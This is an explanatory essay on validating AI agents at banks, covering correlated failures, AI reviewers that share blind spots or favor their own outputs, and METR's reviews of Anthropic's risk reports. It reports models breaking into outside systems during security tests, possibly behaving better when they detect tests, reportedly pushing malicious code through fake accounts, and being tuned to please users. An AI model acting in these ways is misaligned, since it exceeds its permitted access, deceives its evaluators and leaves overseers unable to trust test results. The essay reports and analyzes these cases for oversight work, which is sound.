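Dixon used real daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large companies and a fund that tracks the American stock market. A language model estimated the probabilities of four market states, from "risk-on" to "crisis". Under a fixed rule, the strategy bought the fund when the outlook was good and bet against it when it was bad. The strategy earned 4.4% a year, with a 95% daily VaR of 0.7% and a CVaR of 1.6%. Belief-at-Risk was highest between March and June 2025, a period that included the tariff shock and the fighting between Israel and Iran.

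This is weak evidence about agents, because the language model chose no actions and used no tools. It may also have learned about the events of 2025 in training. Dixon does not test whether high scores came before larger losses, and his table of settings omits η and the probabilities of moving between states. The CVaR in the score covers the previous 60 trading days, so the worst 5% is only three days.

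### When errors coincide

Pooling risks makes the total loss more predictable, but it helps less when agents tend to fail together. In another simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 at the 99% level. The buffer per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 with 256 agents on the same language model.

For a large group of agents, they show that CVaR per agent approaches

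M × p / (1 − c) + μ

where p is the probability of a shared failure, M is what it costs each agent, c is the confidence level and μ is the average cost of ordinary errors. Suppose many banks run the same dispute agent, and one faulty update in 2% of months hits them all. The formula gives $40,000 × 0.02 / 0.05 + $12,000, or $28,000 per bank, barely less than the $29,600 for one bank alone. If each bank's bad days were independent, the figure would approach the expected loss of $12,800.

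A failure shared by 20 such banks would cost them $800,000 in total, too little to threaten the financial system. A shared failure is more worrying when agents trade or send large payments, because one bank's mistake can then change another bank's losses.

Engineers describe shared failures with a beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events that make the whole group fail. If two agents each fail in 2% of months and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.04% of months. With a beta factor of one half, both fail in about 1% of months, 25 times as often. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an engineering standard's expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of diverse design, and infers beta factors about ten times as high for language models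 from seven vendors.

In experiments, agents that ran on the same model often failed together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did. The handoff may explain some of that overlap, but using a different model for the second agent reduced it. Choosing a model from a different vendor did not clearly reduce it further.

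Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Banks that share a model won't necessarily lose the same amount. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that one error can have different financial effects at firms whose customers and additional training differ. For example, one bank's payment software might block mistaken credits that another bank pays. Banks that test an update before adopting it, and adopt it on different dates, are also less likely to fail on the same day.

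### Agents that influence each other

Agents at different banks could also fail together because they react to each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared shock has twice the effect if each agent passes on half of any change in the others' average behavior. They conjecture that even agents using entirely different models would move together if they all deferred more to each other under stress. In an experiment they cite, language models relied on their own information more often than financial professionals did, but nobody has tested whether stress changes that.

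A compromised agent might also spread the problem, through shared software or by persuading other agents to act. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, each compromised agent spreads the problem to an average of 0.8 others through shared software and 0.4 through persuasion. An outbreak through either channel alone would die out, but with both channels a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem through both channels.

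### Probabilities without a loss history

The probability of a shared failure is the hardest number to estimate. A bank that has gone 12 months without a faulty update can be 95% confident only that the monthly chance of one is below about 22%. Much smaller differences in that chance change the estimated loss. The dispute agent's CVaR rises from about $22,000 if 1% of months have a faulty update to about $45,000 if 4% do.

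Nagaraj and Lee invented all their parameters and describe estimating real ones as the central open question. Their simulations closely match their formulas, which checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how often real agents fail. They suggest assuming values for the rarest events and showing how the result depends on those values. Past frequencies are a poor guide where attackers keep adapting.

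Srivastava proposes a more cautious way to report losses, though he has not tested it on a real system either. He separates expected loss from stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. He would report VaR or CVaR only where the bank can defend the whole loss distribution behind it.

For the dispute agent, the bank could report the expected loss of $12,000 a month along with a scenario in which a faulty update causes errors in half the cases, every wrong credit reaches the $500 limit, and staff take three days to notice. The loss in that scenario would be about $500,000. If the board considers this too much, the payment software could cap total credits at $90,000 a day, which would limit the three-day loss to $270,000 however often faulty updates occur.

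## Who can independently review an agent

A daily cap limits how much the dispute agent can lose, but someone must still judge whether the cap is low enough and whether the agent's tests are sound. The agent's builders have a stake in the answer, and the bank's validators can see only part of the evidence. Researchers at a card company have tried using AI agents as reviewers, and AI developers have begun letting outside organizations examine their models.

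### What independence requires

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing. An independent reviewer has separate interests, so they lose nothing if the agent fails, and separate judgment, so they aren't prone to the same mistakes as whoever did the work. If a card manager and a validator both learned the dispute policy from the same out-of-date manual, both will approve a letter that gives the customer the wrong deadline, even though they report to different bosses.

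A reviewer with separate interests and judgment can achieve little without access to the evidence and the skill to understand it. Validators can read the dispute agent's instructions, permissions and logs, but the language model runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor usually withholds its training data and many internal test results, and SR 26-2 accepts that even vendors of ordinary models may withhold code and data. A bank could instead download a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and run the model on its own servers. It would then control which version it used, but it still might not know what text the model was trained on, and nobody can fully explain a model's behavior from its weights.

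The missing information can matter when an agent handles disputes. If the vendor trained the language model to keep users satisfied, the agent may grant credits too readily. Validators can find this by testing the agent on closed disputes, but they can't tell whether the vendor will train the next version the same way. They also can't know that the model has misbehaved for another of the vendor's customers unless someone tells them.

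### Two crews of agents

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) built one crew of agents to develop models and another to review them. All three worked at Discover Financial Services, an American card company, but used only public data.

In the modeling crew, one agent fetched the data and set part of it aside for testing. Others described the data, prepared it, chose a type of model, trained the model and measured its performance on the test data. A writer agent documented the work. Agents in the "model risk management" crew then compared the documentation with a modeling guide, rebuilt the model to see whether the results matched, assessed its conceptual soundness, and altered the test data to see how its performance changed. Each crew also had a judge agent that commented on the other agents' work.

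A person directed both crews. At each step, this person picked an agent from a menu, gave it any extra instructions and decided when the step was finished. On the fraud data, for example, the person told an agent to drop the time column and keep 20% of the transactions for testing. The judge agents reported to the same person, who could correct errors or ask for more tests. Okpala and colleagues also checked every output by running the code separately.

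The crews worked on three tasks. In the table, precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model found. In the fraud task, for example, a positive is a fraudulent transaction. "Shifted data" are test data whose values the review crew altered.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Precision on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
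| Detecting card fraud | 97.6% | 81.6% | 54.1% |
| Approving card applicants | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 97.2% | 72.4% | 52.2% |

The fraud scores imply that the test data contained about 98 frauds. The crew's model caught 80 of them with two false alarms, while the best model from a standard automated program caught 69 with one. On the shifted data, the crew's model still caught about 80 frauds but raised about 68 false alarms. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8% because almost all the transactions were legitimate. The review crew found a weakness that a bank looking only at accuracy would have missed.

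The crew's loan default model was right 93.4% of the time, about as often as the automated program and a popular solution on Kaggle, a data science website. Its accuracy fell to 79.1% on the shifted data, barely above the roughly 78% that comes from predicting that every borrower will repay.

The results for card applicants should have worried a reviewer. Defaults are rarely so easy to predict, and the five most influential inputs included whether the applicant owned a work phone and a mobile phone. A validator would ask whether information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs, or whether there were so few bad applicants that approving everyone would score almost as well. Okpala and colleagues instead took the steady scores as a sign that the model had captured the patterns well.

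Every check missed another error. The paper defines a loan status of 1 as a default, then states that 78% of the loans have that status. The reported scores fit a default rate of about 22%, so that sentence almost certainly swaps the labels. The error doesn't change the results, but a careful reviewer should have caught it.

The experiment shows that agents can carry out many of the steps in a validation when a person directs them, but not how often they would catch a bad model, because none of the tasks used a deliberately faulty one. The crews also reviewed ordinary prediction models. An agent can rebuild such a model from its data and settings and should get nearly the same results, but it can't rebuild the language model inside the dispute agent.

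### Shared models and shared mistakes

The modeling and review crews had a lot in common. GPT-3.5 Turbo ran five of the eight modeling agents and three of the six reviewing agents. The review crew's judge was a copy of the modeling crew's judge with added background in risk management. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the modeling documentation and also checked it against a modeling guide that an AI had generated for the experiment. These agents have no financial stake in the launch, but telling a language model to act as a "Model Validation Analyst" doesn't remove its blind spots.

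Using a different language model as the reviewer helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure was higher in the study of Colombian law.

Language models can also favor their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that this preference was stronger in models better at recognizing their own text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges also favor other models that resemble them. Both studies used models that are now old, but the second found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so the problem may persist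 in newer models.

Suppose the dispute agent grants 100 wrong credits a month and an AI reviewer misses 10% of them, or ten. Now suppose half of the wrong credits come from a misreading of the policy that the reviewer shares, and it misses 90% of those. It then misses 45 of these 50 credits and five of the other 50, for a total of 50. If the bank had tested the reviewer only on other kinds of mistake, it would still expect the reviewer to miss ten. The formula that corrects for a judge's errors would not fix this estimate unless the sample that people labeled included the misreading.

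The information a bank gives a reviewer can also affect the reviewer's accuracy. In Khatchadourian's test involving an expired referral offer, a checking model made far more mistakes when it could see the agent's reasoning. An AI reviewer of the dispute agent should therefore reach its own decision from the card records and the policy before seeing the agent's explanation.

### What AI reviewers can read

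The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can read far more than people can. Reading all of the dispute agent's logs would take 14 people, while an AI reviewer could read them overnight. Even if the reviewer shares some of the agent's blind spots, it may find more errors in 20,000 cases than a person finds in 200.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a faulty setup had given the models internet access. Anthropic found three such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one transcript per minute would need about 77 years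 of full-time work to read them all.

The large search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, since a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in four. Claude was also reviewing the behavior of Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots.

The first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Preparing records for an outside review can therefore reveal problems before the reviewers read anything.

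A bank could have an AI reviewer screen every dispute, while people read the cases it flags and a random sample of those it passes. Validators should first test whether the reviewer catches many kinds of planted errors.

### METR's review of a risk report

Outside reviewers of an AI developer can see some information that its customers can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

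Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also expects its safeguards to stop much of any remaining harm. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can't count as independent because the assessment is about Claude models.

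In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developer intended.

They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

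A model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes less safe as it improves, so a finding of low risk may not hold for the next version. A finding based on strong monitoring would be more likely to carry over. A bank that records only "METR agreed that the risk was low" in its vendor file is missing the reason for that finding, which it needs to decide when to check again.

The review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and ran no tests of their own. They were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence, and a company is more likely to leave out bad news than good news. This weakens their agreement with the report more than their criticism of it.

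In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This resembles ongoing monitoring at a bank, where experience with a model in use supports a conclusion that testing alone could not. METR also found some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

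Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's assessment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about why some newer models behaved better in tests. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected the tests. A bank faces the same doubt about the dispute agent, so validators should give more weight to good results on a random sample of live cases than to equally good results on staged ones.

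### The terms on which outsiders get in

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

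In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of METR's October review.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Any part of the review | Anthropic could veto publication |
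| METR's team at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Certain sensitive information | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each assessor | Confidential information | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the October review. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Removing the veto is still an improvement, because a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and readers cannot detect that.

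A delay in publication matters more to a bank than to most readers. If an assessor found a fault in a language model and OpenAI asked it to wait 30 days before publishing, the dispute agent would handle 20,000 cases before the bank could read about the fault. Waiting can be sensible if publication would help attackers before the developer fixes the problem. The bank's contract could require the vendor to warn the bank privately in the meantime.

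Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Instead, it offers evaluators access to the evidence so they can tell the public what they conclude. These are reasonable grounds for some secrecy, since a full description of a safeguard can show how to get around it. But the company decides what to remove, and the same passage could be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

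Secrecy can keep readers from seeing the evidence behind an independent review, as became clear in November. METR used extensive internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and might help competitors move faster.

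Readers could still see METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so Anthropic could not hide how much it had removed.

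Giving a reviewer more access does not always let outsiders check more. METR saw one internal document for the October review and published its work without redactions. It saw far more for the November assessment, but readers must take much of the result on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

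### How independent the outsiders are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Both have inside access, but the evaluators have less authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, who have legal powers, though they usually keep their findings confidential. As an embedded evaluator, METR can publish its findings but can't make Anthropic change anything.

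*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. METR also received $10 million through a program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges points out that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could end METR's access.

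The ties are a fair concern, because Anthropic itself says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its October criticism of Anthropic's evidence and its November finding about the warning threshold. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have published neither. Both are good evidence that METR judges independently, though they can't show what it might have overlooked.

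The objections about staffing and access have proved stronger. Six reviewers can't follow everything in a company with thousands of employees, so they must choose what to examine, and the company knows better than they do where the problems are. A law or long contract protecting METR's access would help more than stricter rules about whom its staff may know socially. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but it could miss the same kinds of problems in both reviews.

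Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject, since it is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic. Her point about repeatable tests is still a good one, because another organization can run a published test on the next version of the model, whereas an opinion based on private documents applies only to what the assessor saw.

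### What a developer's review tells a bank

Suppose the dispute agent runs on a language model that METR has reviewed and considers low risk. METR assessed whether the model might cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's own argument is mainly about how the company uses its models internally. The agent could still grant 100 wrong credits a month, even if the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

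The reviewers also never saw the bank's own instructions, dispute policy, permissions and payment software, and a fault in any of these can cause harm even if the language model is sound. A developer's tests may not use the version that customers rent. For example, the security tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems ran without the safeguards that come with the released models, as is standard for such tests. Those results may therefore overstate the risk that the bank's version would do the same, and they provide no evidence about how it handles disputes.

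Even so, a good review can change what the bank does. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring gives a bank that rents a Claude model a reason to keep its own logs and alerts instead of waiting for the vendor to report a problem. The search of 481 million transcripts suggests asking any vendor how it looks for incidents and how it knows that its search works. Like a system card, a review can also help validators choose their tests.

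Before relying on a review, the bank should find out which version the review covered, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the main conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The contract could require the vendor to answer these questions and to report incidents involving the same model. If the vendor can't say which version the assessors examined, the bank can read the review for background but should give it no weight in approving the agent.

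Banks could also commission a review closer to their own needs. If ten banks use the same language model for card disputes, they could hire one assessor, negotiate access with the vendor together, and pay for tests with invented disputes, typical payment tools and planted instructions. The vendor has more reason to cooperate with ten customers than with one, and the assessor would need to learn the model only once. Each bank would still have to test its own policy, permissions and software. Any flaw the assessor missed could affect all ten banks, so at least one should have its own validators repeat part of the work.
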